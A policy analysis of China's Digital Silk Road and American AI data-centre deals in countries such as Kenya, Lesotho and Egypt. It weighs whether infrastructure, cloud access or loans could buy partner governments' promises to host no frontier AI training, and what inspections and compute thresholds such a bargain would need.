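In May 2024, during Kenyan President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced plans for a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. With an initial investment of $1 billion, it was to start at about 100 megawatts and might eventually have reached a gigawatt.

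It will not go ahead. The news site Semafor reported this in 2025, and Ruto's remarks confirmed it in May 2026 (Akwagyiram, 2026, *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa*).

The reasons are only partly clear. theCUBE Research blames a lack of power infrastructure, which is plausible because a gigawatt is about two-fifths of Kenya's current peak demand. Akwagyiram emphasises that lenders regard Africa as risky and charge Western developers more, and that customers there have less to spend, so a developer may wait a long time for a profit. The lack of power adds to this financial problem, because a company that has to wait for new power stations, or help pay for them, needs even more revenue to break even.

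Kenya got Huawei's data centre at Konza because the Kenyan treasury had promised to repay China Exim Bank whether or not any customers came. Akwagyiram describes the Chinese approach as shifting risk from African treasuries to Chinese lenders. That seems to me incomplete, since the lender takes the risk of default but the treasury takes the risk that nobody uses the building. Microsoft and G42 decided against a project in which they would have carried the risk of low use themselves.

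Losing the billion-dollar American data centre makes it harder for Kenya to turn down Chinese conditions, because it has less to fall back on. Kenya also has less to promise China, because the largest AI project it might have turned away is gone, though Cassava's smaller "AI factory" remains.

### Lesotho: $6.2 billion and no named lender

Lesotho is a founding member of WAICO, and China has cancelled some of its debts and dropped all tariffs on its exports. Lesotho has also signed a $6.2 billion agreement with an American company, Convalt Energy, for a 900-megawatt AI data centre and a 1,200-megawatt hydropower plant. According to the Fox News article, this is the largest transaction in Lesotho's history and the American embassy helped to secure it.

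That article names no bank, investor or government agency that has agreed to provide the $6.2 billion, and it gives no date for financial close, when lenders commit their money. The deal is best treated as an unfunded plan until a funder is named.

The engineering raises doubts too. The hydropower plant is a pumped-storage scheme, which works like a battery. It uses electricity to pump water uphill and recovers roughly three-quarters of that electricity when the water runs back down through turbines. Frank Garcia, the State Department's senior official for Africa, told Fox News that the project would raise Lesotho's generating capacity by about 1,600 per cent, which implies a current capacity of about 75 megawatts, and make the country a net exporter of electricity. But a 900-megawatt data centre running constantly would use nearly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Because a pumped-storage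 plant uses more electricity than it generates, that power would have to come from new solar or wind farms, or from South Africa.

The $6.2 billion would also not be enough to fill the building with chips. Under the assumptions used for Egypt, 900 megawatts of B300s would cost $18 billion, so another company would have to provide most of them.

If Convalt raises the money, Lesotho will have a site nearly twice the size of YTL's park in Malaysia, and China would have to pay a great deal to keep frontier training out of it. If Convalt fails, Lesotho would give up nothing by promising not to host frontier AI, so China would gain nothing by paying for the promise. Joining WAICO has not stopped Lesotho from seeking an American AI project.

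### Announced sums and committed money

American companies have also won smaller contracts that look more solid. Fox News reports a $100 million contract in Gabon, won against Chinese competition, for two data centres and a gas-fired power plant. It also reports that the American company Cybastion won a $170 million contract in Côte d'Ivoire that includes a data centre.

| Project | Announced value | Sponsor or lender | Latest known position |
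|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, private AI data centre | $1 billion | Vodafone Business, Cassava, Elsewedy | Agreements signed, 20 megawatts planned first |
| Kenya, geothermal data centre | $1 billion | Microsoft, G42 | Will not go ahead |
| Lesotho, data centre and hydropower | $6.2 billion | Convalt Energy | Agreement with the government, no named lender |
| Gabon, two data centres and a power plant | $100 million | American suppliers | Contract secured |
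| Côte d'Ivoire, second national data centre | $66 million | US Export-Import Bank | Finance approved |

The three largest projects total $8.2 billion. Of this, $1 billion is gone and $6.2 billion has no known source. American government finance is confirmed only for the smallest entry, and that approval does not show how much the bank has paid out.

Chinese announcements also call for caution. Zambia's $333 million digital loan fell through after it was signed, and Huawei has so far only submitted a bid in Egypt.

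### Which patron is more dependable

American rules on who may buy AI chips have changed repeatedly since the start of 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published that January, would have sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners would have had unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips, but Adeli notes that Egypt was not among them. The rule would also have required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

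Washington has since negotiated access country by country. In little more than a year, the UAE went from being a restricted buyer to being in the same group as core American allies. That is encouraging for other governments, but Egypt, for example, has no published rule setting out what it would have to do to get the same treatment. A later administration could also revoke any access Egypt was granted. A data centre needs new chips every few years, so its owner depends on American policy long after the first delivery.

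American control over models matters less because users can turn to Chinese ones. OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers choose among many models. Chinese models' share of use there rose from less than 15 per cent to more than 54 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), a republished CNN analysis. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around, so the figure probably overstates how far governments and large firms have moved to Chinese models.

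China's weakness is its shortage of AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, arguing against looser American export controls, writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's AI chip output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That implies a much lower starting point than Epoch's estimate, but by either estimate Huawei would struggle to supply a large foreign cluster and then keep expanding it.

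China is the more dependable supplier of networks and ordinary government data centres, while the United States is the more dependable supplier of advanced chips, as long as its rules don't change. This makes it harder for China to offer infrastructure in exchange for restraint on frontier AI. The American offer is strongest for the countries most able to host frontier AI, and what China supplies most dependably has the least to do with it.

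### Collecting from both, or facing common terms

Rivalry between the United States and China can let partner governments benefit from both sides. Huawei has run Egypt's first public cloud region since 2024, and theCUBE Research observes that American interest in the country grew only after the Chinese bid became public. A Huawei offer that included about $40 million worth of chips prompted the State Department to look for a rival consortium. Egypt has since gained an Nvidia-based project, and no one has reported that it gave up its Chinese cloud or promised either side anything about frontier AI.

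The United States and China both ask governments to take sides. More than two dozen countries and the European Union have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in 2025 to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. But Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project, a research group, told CNN that companies generally prefer to diversify their suppliers. As long as governments can buy from both countries, each has a reason to drop any condition that might drive a customer away.

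China and the United States could instead agree to demand the same promise of restraint. In the earlier example, the Chinese loan is worth $107 million to the government and the American loan $61 million. Suppose restraint would cost the government $80 million. If only China demands it, the Chinese loan leaves the government $27 million better off and the American loan $61 million, so it borrows from the Americans and promises nothing. If both lenders demand it, the American loan would leave the government $19 million worse off than no loan, so it would take the Chinese loan and make the promise.

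An agreement like that would be fragile. The American lender could quietly drop the condition, offer $61 million against China's $27 million, and win the business. China would be tempted to do the same whenever its offer was weaker. Suppliers outside the agreement, such as G42 or Cassava, could also step in, although those that use Nvidia chips would still depend on American export policy.

The United States and China have shown little sign of setting common terms. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, they got no further on AI than a formal dialogue and a channel for communication. The conditions each government already attaches to its money and technology do not overlap either, since Washington's main demand is about Huawei and Beijing's is about Taiwan.

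## What a bargain of infrastructure for restraint would require

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly asked a partner to stay out of frontier AI, but researchers have proposed trades of roughly that kind since 2023. None of their proposals is about the Digital Silk Road, and most assume that the United States or a new international body would provide the benefits. They still address what a country might want in return for restraint and why it might cheat.

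### Proposals to reward restraint with AI

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or build advanced AI and supply it to members. In return, a member might have to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military AI. They call this use of the Collaborative speculative. They also doubt that access alone would do much for poor countries, which also need training, infrastructure and local firms that can use the technology. The Digital Silk Road already supplies some of these, which is the best reason to consider it as a reward for restraint.

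*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists three things that leading AI states could share: the inputs to AI development, such as compute and data; access to finished systems; and money from AI profits or taxes. Leading states could reserve these for countries that join international safety efforts, on the model of "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology. Sharing might also make a race less intense, because a government that expects part of the winner's gains loses less by dropping out.

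*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American policy, distinguishes benefits, such as money or monitored access to a model, from power, meaning a say in how the most advanced models are used. It argues that a state may want power before it gives up something as large as its own advanced AI programme. Huawei can sell a ministry a data centre, but it cannot give a Gulf government a say in what China's leading developers do.

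Two treaty drafts from 2025 set out the promise of restraint in more detail. The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and national safety institutes could pause projects they judged too dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also reviews earlier proposals and identifies three ways to attract signatories: a joint laboratory, shared AI resources, and trade rules that shut out states that don't comply.

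Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned large training runs, tracked AI chips and sent inspectors to data centres. Other states that joined would get security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", while those that refused might face sanctions. A Chinese-built data centre could easily be that infrastructure, but China would be acting with the United States.

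In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that such limits last for a fixed period and then depend on conditions set by a new organisation. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, since nobody could do much to punish them. China could, however, punish a small DSR partner by withdrawing benefits.

### When a government would accept

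A government that weighs only its own gains should promise restraint if

B > O + pV

B is the value of what the recipient country gets for keeping its promise of restraint. O is its outside option, including any income from hosting others' frontier projects. p is its chance of reaching frontier AI alone, and V is the value of doing so.

In an invented example, China offers a poor state a data centre on terms worth $100 million in return for a promise of restraint on frontier AI, and an American lender offers terms worth $60 million without requiring a promise. The state has a 1-in-100,000 chance of reaching the frontier, which would be worth $100 billion, so the expected value of that chance, pV, is $1 million. The government therefore gains from any Chinese offer worth more than $61 million. It accepts the $100 million offer and is $39 million better off than if it had taken the American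 loan and kept its chance of reaching the frontier.

A rich gas exporter with its own AI company and a supply of Nvidia chips might have an outside option worth $2 billion and a 5 per cent chance of reaching the frontier. With the same V, pV is $5 billion, so China would have to offer more than $7 billion, over three times what Chinese lenders promised all of Africa in 2024.

A promise of restraint costs least when the state making it was unlikely to start a frontier programme anyway. The poor state's promise adds only $1 million to the price, because its government is giving up almost nothing. But China would be offering at least $61 million in total to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of a new programme. If each dollar of benefit cost China a dollar, and China had no other reason to make the offer, it would have to value preventing such a programme at $6.1 trillion or more. The rich state's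 deal would cost about $7 billion but remove a 1-in-20 chance, so a valuation of $140 billion would be enough.

China has reasons besides securing restraint to build data centres in poor countries, including sales and goodwill, so it could obtain promises of restraint while offering little extra in return. Those promises would look impressive in a communiqué but have almost no effect on who trains frontier models.

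Nobody knows p or V precisely, and the price for the rich state is very sensitive to both. If its leaders believe their chance is 10 per cent, they will want more than $12 billion, whether or not they are right. But a government gains less from building its own model if it can download one about half a year behind the best. If that lowered V to $20 billion, the original 5 per cent chance would be worth $1 billion and the price would fall to $3 billion.

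The reward can also change p. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that shared technology can tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided, because the technology narrows the gap. If the Chinese package included a large AI cluster and years of expert training, and raised the poor state's chance to 1 in 1,000, pV would be $100 million. A $100 million package would then no longer be enough to keep the government to its promise. A sensible reward helps a country use AI without bringing it much closer to building frontier AI, so it could include government data centres and small clusters but not a site with hundreds of megawatts of power.

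### A narrower promise

The rich state might refuse to give up its own ambitions, whatever China was willing to offer, but still accept smaller duties. It could register large AI clusters, admit inspectors, and refuse to host frontier training by anyone else.

Registration needs a size limit. Scher and colleagues propose that nobody be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. At the 8-bit speeds given earlier, that is about 32 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, or four servers. Almost every ministry with its own cluster would have to put it under monitoring.

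A rule on training also needs a threshold, usually a total number of operations. If China set the threshold too low, the rule would ban the work China was offering to support. The table shows how long the thousand-chip Ascend cluster from the earlier example would take to reach four thresholds, at the same 40 per cent utilisation.

| Threshold, in operations | Where it comes from | Time for 1,000 Ascend 950DTs |
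|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues, training that needs approval | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues, complete ban above this | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 9½ months |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 order, reporting duty | 8 years |

A government could violate the strictest ban in a month with a cluster far too small for frontier work, but under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations it could train almost anything it liked on the same chips. The further training in Lao or Swahili described earlier takes 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is below every threshold in the table.

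So a threshold of 10²⁶ would suit this bargain best today, but not for long. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, by the end of 2028 the thousand-chip cluster could do in nine and a half months what would take it eight years now. The parties would have to lower the threshold regularly, and a government that had agreed to one threshold might want more money to accept a lower one.

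Inspection is easy in a country without large data centres, because inspectors only have to check that none has been built. Scholefield and colleagues list satellite images, infrared imaging and electricity records among the ways to find large data centres, and Laos could hardly hide one that used 100 megawatts. In the Malaysian state of Johor, which already has large data centres, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, until chips can reliably report their own use. Tenants with secrets to protect would dislike this access, and some would go elsewhere.

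Refusing to host frontier training may cost a country less than the full electricity premium. In the earlier example of a 500-megawatt park, that premium was worth $160 million over eight years, or $20 million a year. Under the narrower promise, the park could still rent its chips to companies that run finished models. The country would lose nothing if those companies paid as much as a frontier developer would, and the full $20 million a year if they paid no more than the next-best buyer of the electricity.

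The wording would need care, because a foreign developer could set up a joint company with a local partner and call its training domestic. Banning all frontier training on the territory would be safer, but the rich state would then be giving up its own chance to train frontier models again, and it would want more in return.

A more serious problem is that developers can move. A company that Malaysia turns away can train in Texas instead, so one country's refusal may move the training without preventing it. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. China would therefore need promises from most of the attractive sites, including many outside the DSR, for restraint by hosts to slow developers down.

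Broad coverage would at least make a single small violation matter less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats AI development as a race between two blocs, in which an agreement is less stable the more the first side to defect improves its chance of winning. A host that secretly let in a few thousand chips would barely affect that chance, but a violation the size of the Johor park might matter.

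### Which assets could serve as a reward

A good reward has to be valuable to the partner and hard to get elsewhere. China also needs to be able to withdraw it, or stop adding to it, if the partner breaks its promise.

| Asset | Value to the partner | Can it get the same elsewhere? | Can China withdraw it after a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished government data centre | High for ministries' records | Yes, though poor states struggle to finance one | No, only parts and support |
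| Undersea cable | High where there are few others | Often | Yes if a Chinese company owns it, most cleanly on a branch to one country |
| Cloud access | Grows with use | Usually in large markets, less often in small ones | Yes, within minutes |
| AI chips and spare parts | High | Nvidia's are better, if Washington allows the sale | Only repairs, updates and replacements |
| Open-weight model | High | Yes, anyone can download it | No |
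| Training for staff | Moderate | Yes | Only future places |

Cloud access in a small country best suits such a bargain. A poor state with no American cloud region would miss the service if it lost it, and China could cut it off the day after a breach. But few such countries have a frontier AI project to turn away. In Brazil or Saudi Arabia, customers could switch to Amazon or Google, so the reward would be worth little more than the trouble of switching.

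Supplying chips gives China less leverage than it appears to. If one chip in twenty failed each year and China refused to repair any, a cluster would still have 86 per cent of its chips after three years. Losing access to new chips would do more harm, because the cluster would fall further behind with each generation, but by then the host government might have found another supplier.

China could make its models a better reward by hosting them instead of releasing them for download. *Sharing the AI Windfall* notes that a provider can cut off a user who reaches a model through the provider's servers, but not one who already has the parameters. The essay also suggests sharing compute that can run existing models but not train new ones. A Chinese developer could keep its best model private and give selected governments access through a Chinese cloud. This would meet all three tests for as long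 as the model was clearly better than any available for download. Like licensing downloads, though, it would make Chinese models less appealing.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes AI benefits that spread through markets from benefits that someone deliberately shares. Most of the Digital Silk Road's benefits spread through markets, which leaves China little to put conditions on.

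The timing of the payments matters as much as the choice of asset. Suppose China's $100 million package consists of a $70 million building at the start and $3 million of cloud services a year for ten years. After three years, China has delivered $79 million and can withhold only $21 million. A developer that offered the government more than that, on top of what it already earned, could buy the site. If China had instead paid $10 million a year, it would still have $70 million to withhold by then.

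A loan could also provide a continuing reward for restraint. China Exim Bank could lend $200 million at 5 per cent and cut the rate to 2 per cent in each year that inspectors confirmed the government was keeping its promise. Commercial banks already make loans whose interest rate depends on meeting environmental targets. The rebate would be worth $6 million a year until the government began repaying the principal, and less afterwards. It would give the government a reason to keep complying after a building was finished, when the building itself is the worst asset for enforcement. But $6 million is well short of the $20 million a year that the frontier developer might pay for power, so the rebate would restrain only a government with a smaller offer.

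Nuclear supply agreements are the closest working precedent. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, either of which can produce material for bombs, in return for access to American nuclear technology. A South Korean company then built four reactors there. The Emirates gave up little, because a country can buy reactor fuel abroad, just as a ministry can use AI without training it. Reactors also need fresh fuel every year or two, so suppliers always have something to withhold, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance so that nobody has to trust the seller. Chips need no fuel, so an AI supplier would have less to withhold. Compliance would also be harder to check, because the same chips can run a model or train one, whereas a power reactor cannot enrich uranium. The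 Emirates also secured terms no worse than the United States gave other countries in the region, and a Gulf government would probably want the same from China. Finke attributes states' acceptance of IAEA inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. A government that mainly wants more AI would have less reason to let inspectors in.

### The partner's fear of a cut-off

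Cloud access makes a good reward because China can switch it off, but a cautious government would refuse to depend on it for the same reason. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country can end up more vulnerable than before if it plans around promised benefits and then loses them. They also worry about conditions that stop a recipient from developing competing models or require it to use the provider's cloud. A promise of restraint in exchange for a Chinese cloud would come close to imposing both conditions.

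The contract could limit the damage by letting China withdraw only the reward, such as the interest rebate or access to its newest models, and never a basic service such as the one that runs the tax office. If China did want to end a basic service, it would have to give notice. Six months is a reasonable minimum, because the government in the earlier example needed that long to move its applications to another cloud.

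The partner also has to give notice before leaving the bargain. Finke recommends that a state give four months' warning before leaving an agreement on AI limits, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. With less warning, a partner could announce its departure and have a frontier site running before anyone had responded.

The bargain would also need a way to decide whether a breach has happened. If China decided alone, it could allege a breach whenever it wanted something else, such as support over Taiwan, so a panel that neither side controls would be safer for the partner. Chinese lenders often hold borrowers' cash in escrow accounts. Here China could put its own money into one, and the money would go to the partner if China cut off the partner without a finding of breach from the panel.

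*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small steps that each side can reverse. In a DSR deal, the host government might register its clusters while China built the first part of the data centre, then admit inspectors before China delivered the chips. Neither side would lose much if the other stopped. This approach would suit data centres better than undersea cables, which are unusable until they are complete.

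### Outsiders' doubts about a Chinese monitor

A cloud operator is well placed to notice a frontier training run because it knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Scholefield and colleagues discuss proposals to make cloud companies report heavy use to regulators. Operators could then refuse to serve unlicensed developers. In much of Southeast Asia, the operator would be Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent.

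Outsiders would have good reasons not to rely on Huawei's reports on its customers, since Huawei would want to keep those customers. Some of them would be Chinese companies, and Washington would have no way to know whether Huawei had reported on them as carefully as on everyone else. An American developer would also worry that Huawei was collecting its secrets, because Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work.

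Beijing would have the same doubts about an American operator. Scher and colleagues address this by letting the United States and China each verify compliance for itself, and by giving both a seat on the council that runs the agreement. Such verification would be more convincing than a report from Huawei, but the host country would have to admit inspectors from two rival powers. The host might well refuse if its AI cluster also served the military, as the system Huawei proposed for Egypt would. A government that wanted to be open to inspection would have to put its AI chips in their own building from the start.

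Shared ownership could make a data centre harder to use secretly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a national project could hide the start of a frontier training run more easily than a joint one, whose partners would have to know when the run began and how much compute it used. A data centre with a Chinese supplier, a local operator and a third investor would have the same advantage over one that a single company owned and ran.

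WAICO would probably be a poor choice to host inspectors, because it has no known inspection powers and Washington would be unlikely to trust a body based in Shanghai.

### Whether China would want the bargain

China would be asking its customers to limit their demand for what its companies sell. Huawei already struggles to export its Ascend chips, and a buyer who must also accept inspectors may choose Nvidia instead. A high threshold for restraint would reduce this conflict with sales, since Huawei cannot supply frontier-scale clusters abroad anyway. Some conflict would remain because governments buy AI infrastructure partly for prestige, and a promise to stay small would reduce that prestige.

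The bargain also fits badly with what China tells developing countries. Dennis and colleagues note that China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative makes "shared benefits" a fundamental principle and includes support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. Chinese leaders could present a limit on frontier training as a safety measure that would not affect any ordinary use of AI, but a partner country would ask whether Chinese developers had accepted the same limit, and at present they have not.

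China's interest in limiting its rivals, however, is a reason to support a ban on hosting in the Gulf. American developers would lose most from such a ban, because they have chips, power and willing governments there. Chinese developers have also needed foreign sites, so until recently a ban without exemptions would have hurt both.

That may be changing. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the new rules work, Chinese companies will lose much of their use of Nvidia chips in places like Malaysia. China would then lose less from a ban on frontier training there, and the ban would mostly affect Americans. That would make it more attractive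 to Beijing, but Washington would be even more likely to treat it as an attack on American companies. The rules are only weeks old, though, and Chinese companies have found ways around earlier ones.

China could also want restraint because it fears accidents. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that when the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump their countries should coordinate to guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Even if that concern is sincere, it is a poor reason to offer Laos or Kenya infrastructure in exchange for restraint. Most frontier training happens in the United States and China, so limits in China, or limits that both countries accepted, would reduce the danger far more than promises from host countries. Those promises would become valuable once such limits existed, because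 they would stop developers from moving to a third country to avoid the limits.

China therefore has little reason to offer this bargain on its own. It would be paying for promises that mostly change nothing, complicating Huawei's sales and inviting accusations of hypocrisy. The bargain makes much more sense as part of an agreement with the United States. Partner countries would then have fewer alternatives, because neither power would offer frontier projects without conditions. The two powers could check each other's work, and China could contribute data centres and cloud services as the "AI infrastructure for allowed use" that Scher and colleagues describe.

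### How far the two governments have got

Washington and Beijing took a few steps in that direction in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of those talks.

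During Xi's state visit later that week, the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and does not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and almost any definition of global governance would include a treaty that sent inspectors to data centres in third countries.

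Bessent gave a slightly fuller agenda on 10 November, when he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help them decide which models are dangerous enough to restrict. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

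After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Xinhua's account mentions only human control of AI in general. The commitment Bessent described is meaningful if both sides keep it, but it covers how armed forces use AI and doesn't limit how large a model anyone may train.

The two governments have announced nothing about training limits, inspections or what third countries may host. In the week of the summit, the United States was tightening its chip restrictions, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss import duties and the tariff truce.
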